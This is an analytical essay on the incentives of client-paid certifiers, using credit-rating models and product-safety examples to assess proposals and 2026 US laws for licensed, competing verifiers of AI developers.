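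Suppose each client brings in an equal share s of a certifier's profit. One client wants a certificate it doesn't deserve. If the certifier refuses, the client finds a more lenient certifier with probability q and leaves for good. If the certifier agrees, people discover the false certificate with probability p and the certifier loses its whole business. Either loss begins in the next period.

Let F be the value today of all the profit the certifier expects from the next period onwards. On average, refusing costs it q × s × F, and lying costs it p × F. Honesty pays when

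p ≥ s × q.

The discount factor in F appears in both costs, so it cancels. An impatient certifier cares less about losing either its reputation or the client.

If q is 1, meaning a refused client always finds a looser certifier, a certifier with six clients stays honest only if a lie has at least a 17% chance of being exposed. With sixty clients, the chance needs to be only about 1.7%. If a refused client has an even chance of finding a looser certifier, the six-client figure halves to about 8%. According to Barnett, more than 66,000 manufacturers used UL's mark in 2009, so even a tiny chance of exposure could be enough to keep UL honest. Rothbard's comparison of a private court with Macy's relies on the same arithmetic.

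This calculation assumes that the client offers only its usual fee. A side payment, such as a consulting contract, makes lying more attractive, and the discount factor then matters. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, a one-off payment equal to a year's total profit raises the six-client figure from 17% to about 28%.

The sum also treats the certifier as a single person. Barnett points out that a certifier can't watch everything its employees do, and that some of them can gain by risking its reputation. An employee who handles one client may depend on that client for her whole bonus. For her, s is close to 1 however many clients the firm has.

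Exposure may not destroy the business, either. Barnett argues that users of an established certifier put up with some failures because switching is costly. If an exposed certifier loses only a quarter of its business, p has to be four times as high: 67% with six clients and about 7% with sixty. If it loses less than a sixth and q is 1, a certifier with six clients gains by lying even when exposure is certain.

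Exposure may also come late. If it comes five years after the client would have left, and a dollar a year from now is still worth 90 cents today, the six-client figure again rises to about 28%.

Telling more than one lie can strengthen or weaken a certifier's reason to stay honest. If the client needs a fresh false certificate every year, the risk of exposure builds up, and a yearly chance of only about 2% is enough to keep the six-client certifier honest. But a certifier that lies for several clients at once can lose its business only once. Suppose each lie has a 20% chance of coming out, independently of the others. A single lie is unprofitable because the certifier expects to lose 20% of its business to save 17%. With three lies, the chance that at least one comes out is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, while the three clients bring in 50% of the profit, so lying becomes slightly profitable. A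 certifier that would refuse one bad client might therefore issue false certificates if half its clients had unsafe products in the same year.

### How rivals change the odds

A new certifier gives refused clients somewhere to go, which raises q, and takes clients from existing certifiers, which raises s. If one certifier has sixty clients, s is 1/60. If ten certifiers share those clients equally, s is 1/6 for each, and the chance of exposure has to be ten times as high to keep them honest.

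Defenders reply that rivals also make a certifier's failings more likely to be exposed. Daniel Klein writes that competing sellers, which include certifiers, expose each other's failings through advertising, product comparisons and contests. He adds that people who rely on certifiers can test them with decoys, unannounced inspections and second opinions. For example, an insurer could send a certified model to another certifier and stop accepting the first one's certificates if the results differed greatly.

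The more clients a certifier has, the less extra exposure is needed to keep it honest. If a rival's arrival raises q from 0.5 to 1, p must rise by about 8 percentage points to keep a certifier with six clients honest, but by less than 1 point for a certifier with sixty.

People who rely on certificates can also lower q by refusing weak ones. A client gains little from a looser certifier if insurers and customers ignore its mark. Customers don't all have to be experts, because a shop that insists on the UL mark protects those who have never heard of it. Econlib makes a similar case for middlemen in markets where people buy too rarely to learn from experience.

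Barnett doubts that a market with many certifiers would be strict, because he thinks competition would erode the profit that gives each one a reason to take care. Similarly, a bootmaker who sells at a perfectly competitive price has no extra profit to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler's premium survives because buyers refuse anything cheaper, but a client will refuse a cheap certifier only if the people who read its certificates would reject them.

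Barnett also finds that mature certification markets usually have four or fewer leading firms, partly because a newcomer needs years to build a reputation. The leading firms would lose a lot if they were caught lying, but they have few rivals to catch them.

Those rivals also need evidence to examine. Anyone can buy a toaster with a UL mark and test it. A rival certifier can test an AI model once it is on sale, but it can't see the training records or internal logs unless the developer shares them. The developer has little reason to help discredit its own certificate.

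## The case for licensed, competing AI verifiers

A government, unlike a rival certifier, can order a developer to open its records to an examiner. It can also shut down a certifier that lies. Several writers on AI policy therefore want to keep private certifiers competing for clients, but under government oversight. The government would decide what results it wants and license private firms to check whether developers achieve them.

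Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call these firms private regulators. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, calls them private governance bodies, and Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for them, calls them independent verification organizations (IVOs). "Verifier" here covers all of them, although some would also write rules and collect fines.

### Regulatory markets

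Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two weaknesses in the usual ways of regulating AI. Legislators and officials can't write technical rules fast enough to keep up with the technology. Industry bodies can write them, but nobody elected those bodies to decide how much danger or discrimination the public should accept. Hadfield and Clark would give the second job to governments and the first to a new industry:

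1. A government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private firms apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve it.
3. Companies that build or use the technology must hire a licensed firm, but they can choose which one and can switch.
4. The firm sets its own detailed requirements and monitors its clients.
5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the firm's licence.

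Hadfield and Clark want to involve private firms mainly to attract investment. They expect that controlling AI will take new technology, much of it using AI itself, and they doubt that governments will take the financial risks needed to build it. A licensed market would give investors a reason to back several competing methods, and give engineers who now work on safety inside AI companies a reason to leave and start their own firms.

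Developers might pick the most lenient firm. Hadfield and Clark reply that licensed firms would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because every firm would have to achieve the outcome the government set to keep its licence. They made the same claim in an early version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

This works only if the government can tell when a verifier falls short. Officials can count car crashes, but a catastrophe caused by a frontier model should be rare even under a poor verifier. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict verifier's clients each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in any year and a lax verifier's clients each have a 2% chance. If each verifier has three clients, the strict one has a 74% chance of a clean record after ten years and the lax one has a 55% chance, so ten years of results would give the licensor very little evidence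 of which was which.

Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models deals with this by changing what the government measures. Verifiers would attack a model to see whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon. An expert group would license them if their work justified "high confidence" that the model resisted the best known attacks. The experts would judge the quality of the tests because they would have no record of biological attacks to count. That is a sensible substitute, but it brings back much of the technical work that the scheme was meant to spare the government. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how difficult it still is to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

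Hadfield and Clark describe two further protections. Verifiers would have a reason to expose rivals who cheat, and officials would have perhaps five or ten verifiers to watch instead of a thousand companies. They also accept that the scheme would fail if governments didn't pay for proper oversight, and cite the credit rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings.

Competition among verifiers would be difficult to establish at the frontier of AI because there are so few companies. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market in verifiers. If six developers were shared equally among three verifiers, each verifier would have two clients and would lose half its business by refusing one. By the reasoning in the previous section, it would need to face about a 50% chance of exposure to stay honest, if the refused client were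 sure to find someone more lenient. Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share and easy switching to keep the market competitive. Both would help hold down prices, but they would also make each client more important and its threat to leave more believable. A licence has to offset this by adding a real risk of detection.

### Ball's removable shield

Ball (2025), then a fellow at Fathom, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer that joined one would have an audit every year. In return, nobody could sue it for injury or property damage caused by other people's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

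Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern technologies that everything else depends on. People who lose money to phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he argues that AI will soon be just as basic to the economy. He also worries that, without a scheme like his, judges and juries with no special knowledge would set the first safety standards one case at a time. Joining would be optional, so developers could choose between his system and ordinary liability.

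Protection from lawsuits would be a large regulatory licence, so developers would have a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier. Ball would address this by making clients of the same verifier depend on each other. If a verifier neglects its work and one of its clients causes major harm, the commission can revoke the verifier's licence, and every other client loses its protection too.

This should make a lenient verifier less attractive as it gains clients. Suppose each client has a 3% chance a year of causing a disaster that ends the verifier's licence. A developer that shares the verifier with one other company then has a 3% chance a year of losing its protection because of another client's disaster. If it shares the verifier with five other companies, the chance is about 14%.

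But the threat of revocation also becomes harder to carry out. If one verifier had certified most of the frontier developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong, so officials might well hesitate. Ball calls the penalty a "blunt instrument" and expects the commission to save it for serious misconduct. That leaves little to deter a verifier that loosens its standards slightly every year. The threat is also weaker if the other clients can get a new certificate elsewhere within weeks.

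Ball would have verifiers examine whole companies, because developers update their models almost weekly. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) instead propose tying each finding to one version of a system in one use, and requiring another review when the version changes. Ball's approach can cover a developer's internal testing, where the OpenAI break-in of July 2026 began. But a company-wide certificate gives a hospital less information about the product it is buying.

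### Why bounties fail

Governments can combine licences with payments. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of paying verifiers in a model of Hadfield and Clark's market. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is earning more.

In the model, pairs of AI companies race to release a new capability. In the main example, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. A careful verifier catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and the company then has to slow down. A cheap verifier never catches an unsafe company but earns 1 unit more because it spends less on tests and staff. Companies can see how much effort a verifier makes before they decide how safe to be.

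Under a bounty, the government pays only the verifiers that catch an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, it pays every verifier but takes the money back from any that miss an unsafe company. The table applies their formulas to a payment of 1.2 units.

| What the AI companies do | Bounty: careful verifier earns | Bounty: cheap verifier earns | Vigilant: careful verifier earns | Vigilant: cheap verifier earns |
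|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never work safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Work safely only under a careful verifier | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because of the bottom row, where companies behave well when a careful verifier is watching. The verifier then catches nobody, earns no bounty and gives up on expensive tests, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A bigger bounty doesn't solve this. Above about 1.67 units, careful testing would be profitable against companies that never work safely, but the bounties would stop once those companies adapted to the tests.

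The vigilant payment rewards the careful verifier for deterring violations. Careful testing pays in the bottom row if

g > (r_L − r_H)/(1 − p_L²),

where g is the government's payment, r_L and r_H are the profits of a cheap and a careful verifier before that payment, and p_L is the cheap verifier's chance of catching an unsafe company. Since p_L is zero here, the payment only has to exceed the 1 unit that a careful verifier gives up.

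Vigilant payments don't keep every verifier careful, even in the model. If companies become safe out of habit, as in the top row, a cheap verifier earns 1 unit more than a careful one because there are no unsafe companies for it to miss. Verifiers then become less careful, and some companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues also compared this market with a government that inspects companies directly and catches just as many unsafe ones. The government deterred unsafe work more completely, but it also slowed companies in cases where the gains from speed outweighed the risk. However, their basic measure of welfare counts only the payoffs to AI companies. When they added large harms to other people, slowing companies too much was no longer an important concern, so the market's main advantage over direct inspection mattered much less.

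The model also matches companies with verifiers instead of letting companies choose, which is the choice that matters most for client-paid assurance. Bova and colleagues do expect that companies in a free market would pay more for a verifier they thought would favour them. A simple extension of their condition, which is not in their paper, shows how this could raise the government payment needed to make careful testing worthwhile. Suppose developers pay a cheap verifier 2 units extra, and the government discovers only a quarter of the violations that verifier misses. The careful verifier now gives up 3 units, and the cheap one keeps its government payment three times out of four. The payment would have to exceed 3 ÷ 0.25, or 12 units. In the original model, the government always discovers a miss, and just over 1 unit is enough.

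So vigilant payments need a government that can find violations without relying on the verifier, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that, even in schemes without public money, a rating system that credits verifiers for exposing unsafe companies can act as a bounty. Under such a system, a verifier whose clients never misbehave would appear to have achieved nothing.

### California's law without the shield

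Fathom's model has gone furthest in California. Fathom sponsored Senate Bill 813, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

The bill originally proposed something close to Ball's bargain. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025, and Plural Policy's *SB 813* records its old title, "Multistakeholder regulatory organizations". The Attorney General would have designated these bodies for three years at a time. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This was weaker than the full protection Ball preferred, though he had accepted such a presumption as a fallback.

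The presumption disappeared when the authors rewrote the bill around a state commission and IVOs, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes that arrangement as it stood in the 5 January 2026 version. The version that passed also dropped the commission and gave its work to the state's Government Operations Agency.

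The California Senate gave SB 813 its final approval on 30 August 2026, by 37 votes to none, but the bill's proposed shield from lawsuits had failed. Some commentators wrote that month that the bill itself had failed. LawAI's reference to a failed California bill that offered such a shield fits the 2025 version.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. No developer has to hire one. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result.

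That rule stops a developer from offering double the fee for a pass, but the developer can still hire a different verifier next year, which pressures verifiers to cater to their clients.

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The committee's account of the June text lists no such provision, so it seems to be a late addition. The provision mentions only that an audit took place, though a court would presumably want to know whether the system passed. Developers have much less reason to seek a certificate than they did under the original presumption, and also less reason to seek a worthless one.

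The grounds for suspending an IVO under SB 813 include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and failure to follow appropriate standards, but they don't expressly include a poor safety record among the systems it has assessed. Hadfield and Clark, by contrast, wanted governments to judge verifiers by results. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but the act doesn't require it to list the systems it assessed or how many passed. Outsiders will therefore struggle to tell whether IVOs are becoming less strict.

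Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell an audit covered by the act without registering. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. In the summary of the final act, the ban covers only the period of the audit. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) records the agency's estimate that the 2025 version would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year.

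### Other states and Congress

Kalkar and colleagues reviewed the American laws and proposals as they stood in October 2026. Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May, sets up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Taking part is voluntary, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

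Illinois went further and made audits compulsory. Under SB 315, which became law in July, large frontier developers must have an outside audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the law doesn't name a body to license them. Much will depend on whether an auditor can rely on a developer's fees and still be financially independent.

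The federal FRONTIER AI Act would require large frontier developers to get an assessment every six months from an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. Members of both parties introduced the bill in July 2026. It had not passed by October, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The table compares these designs with the two academic proposals. Its judgement that the developer would probably choose and pay the verifier is based on LawAI's finding about the leading IVO proposals.

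| Design | Must developers take part? | Who chooses and pays the verifier? | What does an assessment earn? | Who can remove the verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | The developer, from a licensed list | Compliance with the law | The government that licensed it |
| Ball | No | The developer chooses and probably pays | Protection from lawsuits over misuse | A government commission |
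| California SB 813 | No | The developer chooses and may pay market rates | Relevant evidence in court | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut pilot | No | Probably the developer | Supporting evidence in civil cases | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Probably the developer | Compliance with the law | No licensing body named |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months | Probably the developer | Compliance with the law | Department of Commerce |

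Under the voluntary laws, a developer can stay away if it expects to fail or thinks the reward is too small. Compulsory laws bring in these reluctant developers, but they are also the ones most likely to look for an easy verifier. A compulsory scheme therefore needs a stronger licensor than a voluntary one, yet Illinois has made audits compulsory without naming any licensor.

Another federal proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would weaken the outside checks on verifiers. The discussion draft from June 2026 would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would risk only its reputation and its licence.

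### One licensor above the competitors

Hadfield and Clark borrow the word "polycentric" from regulatory theory, where it describes a system that relies on many different bodies. Friedman's courts are polycentric in a stronger sense, because no authority stands above them. In a licensed market, verifiers can disagree about methods, but a single licensor, the government, decides which of them may operate and, in Hadfield and Clark's version, what counts as success.

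Licensing is a large departure from private law, but it could give bystanders someone to act for them, which client-paid certification does not. A licensor can refuse to admit verifiers that ignore bystanders' interests. But unlike a protection agency, it doesn't lose customers when it does this badly. Hadfield and Clark admit that their model can't make up for a government that lacks the will to regulate the technology industry.

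Greenspan's warning about the dishonest but officially approved securities dealer applies here too. Ball counts a certificate's "quasi-government" standing as an advantage because it would help developers win corporate customers. But that standing would also let a new verifier with no record rely on the state's reputation. California's agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, though buyers may not read it.

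Competition could return at the level of governments if several of them issued licences. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven verifiers of facial recognition software and three countries that each decide which verifiers to accept. A developer would choose its verifier partly by the markets it wanted to enter. No world authority would stand above the three countries, so this part of the plan does resemble polycentric law. Each country could refuse a verifier that it thought too lenient. But Hadfield and Clark expect developers to lobby a country that refuses their preferred verifier, and a poorer country might save money by relying on checks made elsewhere.

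## The case that client-paid certification loosens over time

Critics of client-paid certification argue that the market will keep producing lax verifiers, which is why a licensor has to watch for them. The critics disagree about why this happens. Some of their arguments depend on certifiers lying for money, but the simplest one applies even if every certifier is honest.

### Honest certifiers, inflated scores

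Suppose several certifiers score an AI model for safety on a scale from 0 to 100, and its true score is 70. Each certifier's scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about a third of them are off by more than 10 points. The developer collects several scores and publishes only the highest.

Two such scores differ by about 11 points on average, and the higher one is about half that distance above the true score, so the published score averages 75.6. That average rises to about 78.5 with three certifiers and about 81.6 with five. In standard deviations, the published score is too high by about 0.56 with two certifiers, 0.85 with three and 1.16 with five.

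These figures assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If three quarters of the variance in the errors came from something the certifiers shared, such as a common set of tests, the inflation would halve. But the shared error would remain, and further opinions wouldn't reveal it.

A reader who knew that every developer asks three certifiers could subtract 8.5 points from each published score. The deduction would penalise a developer that asked only one and couldn't prove it. So once readers expect shopping, even a developer that dislikes it has a reason to shop.

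Issuers have paid for bond ratings since the 1970s, so critics who blame ratings shopping for the inflated ratings of the 2000s have to explain the delay. In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that shopping began to inflate ratings as securities became more complex. Honest agencies will mostly agree about a simple bond, so its issuer gains little by approaching several of them. They disagree more about a complicated security, which gives the issuer a wider range of ratings to pick from.

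In the example above, a second opinion adds 5.6 points on average. If the errors had a standard deviation of only 2 points, it would add 1.1. A developer that needed a gain of three points to justify buying another assessment would buy one in the first case but not in the second. Published scores can therefore rise over time without any certifier lowering its standards. AI models probably resemble the complicated security, because assessors find it hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they intend.

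### Selling a good rating

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds catering, in which a rating agency inflates a rating to win the issuer's fee. In the model, the agency announces its fee, examines a bond and shows the issuer the rating it proposes. The issuer pays only if it publishes that rating, and no issuer pays for a bad one, so the agency earns nothing by proposing a bad rating. If the agency gives a good rating to a bond it believes is bad, and the bond defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on.

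Sophisticated investors can work out when the agency has a reason to lie, while trusting investors take ratings at face value. Trusting investors aren't necessarily foolish. They may be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on their investments' performance, or managers whom regulations restrict to highly rated bonds.

An agency with no rivals lies if

2αV_G − V_0 > e × d × L.

Here α is the share of trusting investors. Each would buy two units of a well-rated bond at price V_G. Without a rating, the issuer could sell one unit to every investor at price V_0. The left side is therefore the most an issuer would pay for a false rating. On the right, e is the accuracy of the agency's test, d is the chance that a bad bond defaults, and L is the future profit the agency loses if investors catch it.

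Suppose, with invented figures, that V_G is 19, V_0 is 26, the test is 90% accurate, half of all bad bonds default and the agency has 15 to lose. The expected cost of lying is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 15, or 6.75. If 80% of investors are trusting, a false rating is worth 4.4, so the agency stays honest. If 90% are trusting, it is worth 8.2, so the agency lies.

Bolton and colleagues expect more ratings inflation in booms, when more investors are trusting and a bad product is less likely to fail soon. They also expect agencies to favour clients that bring in a lot of business, which is consistent with the earlier condition p ≥ s × q.

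Adding a second agency affects the temptation to lie in two opposing ways. A second good rating raises the bond's price by less than the first, so each agency can charge less for a false good rating. But each agency also has less future profit to protect. In a simple two-period version of the model, these effects cancel out.

A second agency does harm by letting issuers shop for ratings, even when both agencies are honest. If each agency is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they disagree about 18% of bonds. When they disagree, their opinions cancel out, and the bond has an even chance of being good. But the issuer publishes only the favourable opinion, so trusting investors think the chance is 90%. Bolton and colleagues find that an honest monopoly therefore serves the market better than two honest competitors.

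This result holds only if a large enough share of investors are trusting, since nobody can profit from shopping for ratings if all investors see through it. The exception is that two honest agencies do better than one dishonest monopoly. The damage comes more from concealment than from the number of agencies. In the model, requiring every issuer to buy a rating from both agencies would work better than leaving the two agencies in an unregulated market.

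If issuers had to pay before seeing the rating, the agency would have no reason to lie, because a bad rating would earn as much as a good one. California's ban on fees that depend on an audit's result follows the same logic. But issuers could still hide bad ratings, and an agency that already had its fee would have little reason to spend money on careful tests. Bolton and colleagues think somebody would then have to oversee the agencies' methods.

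*Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) models rating agencies that weigh fees against reputation. In the model, competing agencies inflate their ratings more than a monopoly would.

### Spending a good name

In *Rating the raters* (2009), Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet found that a strong reputation can make lying more attractive to a rating agency, whereas Greenspan thought that a firm would protect a reputation that had taken years to build. In the paper's model, an agency stays honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates its ratings every time.

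*Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of this literature by Jeon and Lovo (2013), explains how a rating agency's standards can loosen. Investors don't know whether the agency is committed to the truth or tells it only when that is profitable. The more they trust the agency, the more it can charge for a high rating. It earns no fee for a low one, because the project doesn't go ahead. An agency that cares only about profit can therefore tell the truth until investors trust it, and then charge for high ratings that projects don't deserve. This may produce a cycle of strictness and laxity rather than the steady decline that "race to the bottom" suggests.

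A rough calculation, not from Mathis and colleagues, shows why income from other sources matters. Suppose a certifier could double its income from complex products for one year by passing every client, at a 3% risk of being exposed and losing a business worth ten years of its total income. The expected loss is 0.3 of a year's total income, so lying is profitable if complex products bring in more than 30% of the total.

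By this reasoning, a large accounting firm that assesses a few AI models would be safer than a specialist that does nothing else, provided the firm's other income comes from other clients. If it also sells consulting to the developer, the developer has more business to take away.

A certifier may even become known among its clients as lenient while the public still thinks it is strict. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Frenkel (2011) in which this can happen to a rating agency because issuers know the quality of their own bonds, so they notice leniency that investors can't see. With only half a dozen frontier AI developers, they could quickly learn from one another which certifiers are lenient.

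### Why a lax certifier can survive

Barnett points out that certifiers fail so regularly that their failures should surprise nobody. For example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron, and prestigious accountants and lawyers missed the fraud at WorldCom, a telecommunications firm that had inflated its earnings by $11 billion. Barnett finds it more puzzling that markets for certification keep growing despite these failures.

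Barnett's explanation is that newcomers are slow to earn trust and users face switching costs. Both protect an established certifier's profits, which gives it a reason to be careful, but they also let it save money by being less careful. He expects it to "shade" on quality until its users are almost ready to try a rival, check products themselves or leave the market. This laxity would be limited, since a certifier that made no effort would lose its users.

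Jeon and Lovo find another obstacle for newcomers in their own model. When a new agency honestly gives a project a low rating, the project gets no funding and nobody learns whether the agency was right, so the agency can't build a record from its low ratings. A new AI verifier could have the same trouble. If it persuades a developer to hold back a dangerous model, it prevents the accident that would have proved its judgement sound.

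Barnett thinks that more liability, like more competition, could reduce the profits that make care worthwhile, so he looks instead at how certifiers are organised. Managers of a non-profit, a partnership or a mutual (a firm that its users own) have less opportunity to keep the money saved by cutting corners. Barnett finds that most leading certifiers of consumer and industrial goods take one of these forms, and that they seem to fail less often. Nearly all the leading financial certifiers abandoned these forms in the years before the 2008 crisis. Other things also changed in finance during those years, so the timing is at most suggestive. Still, it raises the possibility that a certifier loosens because its owners change, even if its clients and rivals stay the same.

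### Models in which competition helps

In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) reached almost the opposite conclusion about monopoly. In his model, a certifier with no rivals reveals only whether a product meets a minimum standard, and still captures much of the gain from trade. Competition can force certifiers to reveal everything they know.

In a simplified example with invented figures, three sellers have products worth 0, 50 and 100 to a buyer. Each seller knows the value of its own product, but buyers don't. A monopoly certifier charges 50 for a certificate that every product can get. Buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, and they pay 50, the average value, for a certified one. All three sellers buy the certificate, so the certifier earns 150 without telling buyers anything about the value of each product. If it charged one flat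 fee for revealing exact values, it could earn at most 100, either from two sellers at 50 or from one at 100.

Now suppose a rival certifier offers to reveal each product's exact value for a fee of 40. The seller of the best product gains 60 by switching, and the seller of the middling one gains 10. Only the worthless product keeps the first certificate, so buyers stop paying for products that carry it. The first certifier then has to reveal more or close.

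*Coarse Grades* observes that Underwriters Laboratories and similar certifiers typically award a pass or fail label and keep the exact test results confidential. But the argument for competition depends on buyers noticing this vagueness. If buyers had believed that every certified product was worth 100, the rival's exact certificate would not have raised the best seller's price, and the rival could have competed only on its fee.

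Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, also assume fully rational buyers, and they question the value of regulating fees. In the same example, a certifier that could vary its fee would reveal every value, charge 50 to the middling seller and 100 to the best one, and again earn 150. A rule requiring flat fees would lead it to issue the vague certificate again. Its profit would be the same and the products would still sell, but buyers would know less. This result is less reassuring for AI safety, because Pollrich and Strausz assume that selling the product is always worthwhile and count only the gains to the certifier, buyer and seller. A vague certificate on a dangerous model could harm people outside the sale.

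Much of the disagreement between these models comes from what they assume about hidden opinions and about readers.

| Model | Who sees an unfavourable opinion? | What do readers understand? | What does a rival certifier do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skreta and Veldkamp | The client, which can hide it | Some take ratings at face value | Gives clients more ratings to pick from |
| Bolton and colleagues | The agency and the issuer, which can hide it | Trusting investors believe ratings; sophisticated ones allow for lies and concealment | Usually makes the market less efficient |
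| Mathis and colleagues | Concealment plays no part, because a low rating stops the project | They learn from results but can't be sure the agency is honest | The model has only one agency |
| Lizzeri | The certifier chooses what to reveal | They are fully rational | Can force full disclosure |
| Pollrich and Strausz | Everyone, because the client can't hide a certificate | They are fully rational | The model has only one certifier |

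Other models fall between these positions. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who don't yet know how good their product is and can choose whether to disclose a test result. When sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail tests tend to prevail, and a monopoly certifier would set a higher standard. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) finds that when certifiers compete, the leader sets a high standard and the follower a minimal one. Competition therefore doesn't push every certifier to a minimal standard, and a seller can show that its product is good by choosing the strict certifier.

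Bizzotto studies how much effort issuers put into the quality of their products. Competition between rating agencies can encourage more effort than monopoly when agencies care little about their reputation, but otherwise monopoly encourages more. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley argue that reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay, although some distortion remains because issuers needn't disclose every rating they buy. They worry more about regulators relying on ratings than about issuers paying for them.

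Jeon and Lovo conclude that theory gives no clear answer on whether more competition among rating agencies is good for society. That is a fair reading, but which side has the stronger argument depends on the market. Lizzeri's argument is strongest where readers can see which certificates are vague and assume the worst about uncertified products. The critics' argument is stronger where clients can hide bad results and many readers believe whatever they see.

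### The charge against AI verifiers

Supporters of independent verification organizations expect competition to make private verifiers improve their standards and keep them current. LawAI calls it a "key design flaw" that the verifiers would compete for the business of the developers they judge, which gives them a financial incentive that might conflict with high safety standards.

Letting developers choose their verifier can inflate scores even where fees can't depend on the result. If a developer could consult all five of the verifiers that Connecticut's pilot may approve and disclose only the best score, that score would be too high by about 1.16 standard deviations, even if all five verifiers were honest.

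Whether a verifier gains by catering to its clients depends on who reads the certificate. An insurer with money at risk might examine the verifier's methods, as the sophisticated investors in Bolton and colleagues' model would. A purchasing manager who only needs to show that a product has a certificate is closer to their trusting fund manager. LawAI is therefore right to say "might", since the fee tempts the verifier to cater but doesn't guarantee that catering will be profitable.

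At least one developer takes the risk seriously. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026 that calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping among evaluators.

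## Why the credit rating agencies failed

Bond ratings are more than a century old. The source of payment, the number of competing agencies and the law changed at different times, so researchers can test what makes a certifier loosen its standards.

John Moody published the first ratings in April 1909, in a book that he sold to investors. No law referred to the ratings, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they changed bond yields, so investors must have learned something new from them.

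In the 1930s, regulators began using credit ratings to decide which investments banks could hold. Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* traces the practice to 1931 and finds that hundreds of regulations referred to ratings by the end of the century. In 1975 the SEC created a category of nationally recognized rating agencies, whose ratings counted under its rules. Smith and Wright's *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* traces the category's origins to 1971.

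By then the agencies had switched from charging investors to charging issuers, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites one explanation for the change, that cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying. That fits Daniel Klein's account of why certifiers end up working for sellers.

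The agencies' worst failure was in rating structured debt. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, so the top one can be safe even if many of the loans are not. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) divide a pool of bonds or loans in the same way, and these pools often included the riskier tranches of mortgage securities. Banks issued about $1.7 trillion of securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) between 2001 and 2006, according to Manns's *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform*.

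The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating. A Senate subcommittee reported that the agencies later cut more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk (below BBB−). Manns puts losses from the subprime crisis at more than $1 trillion.

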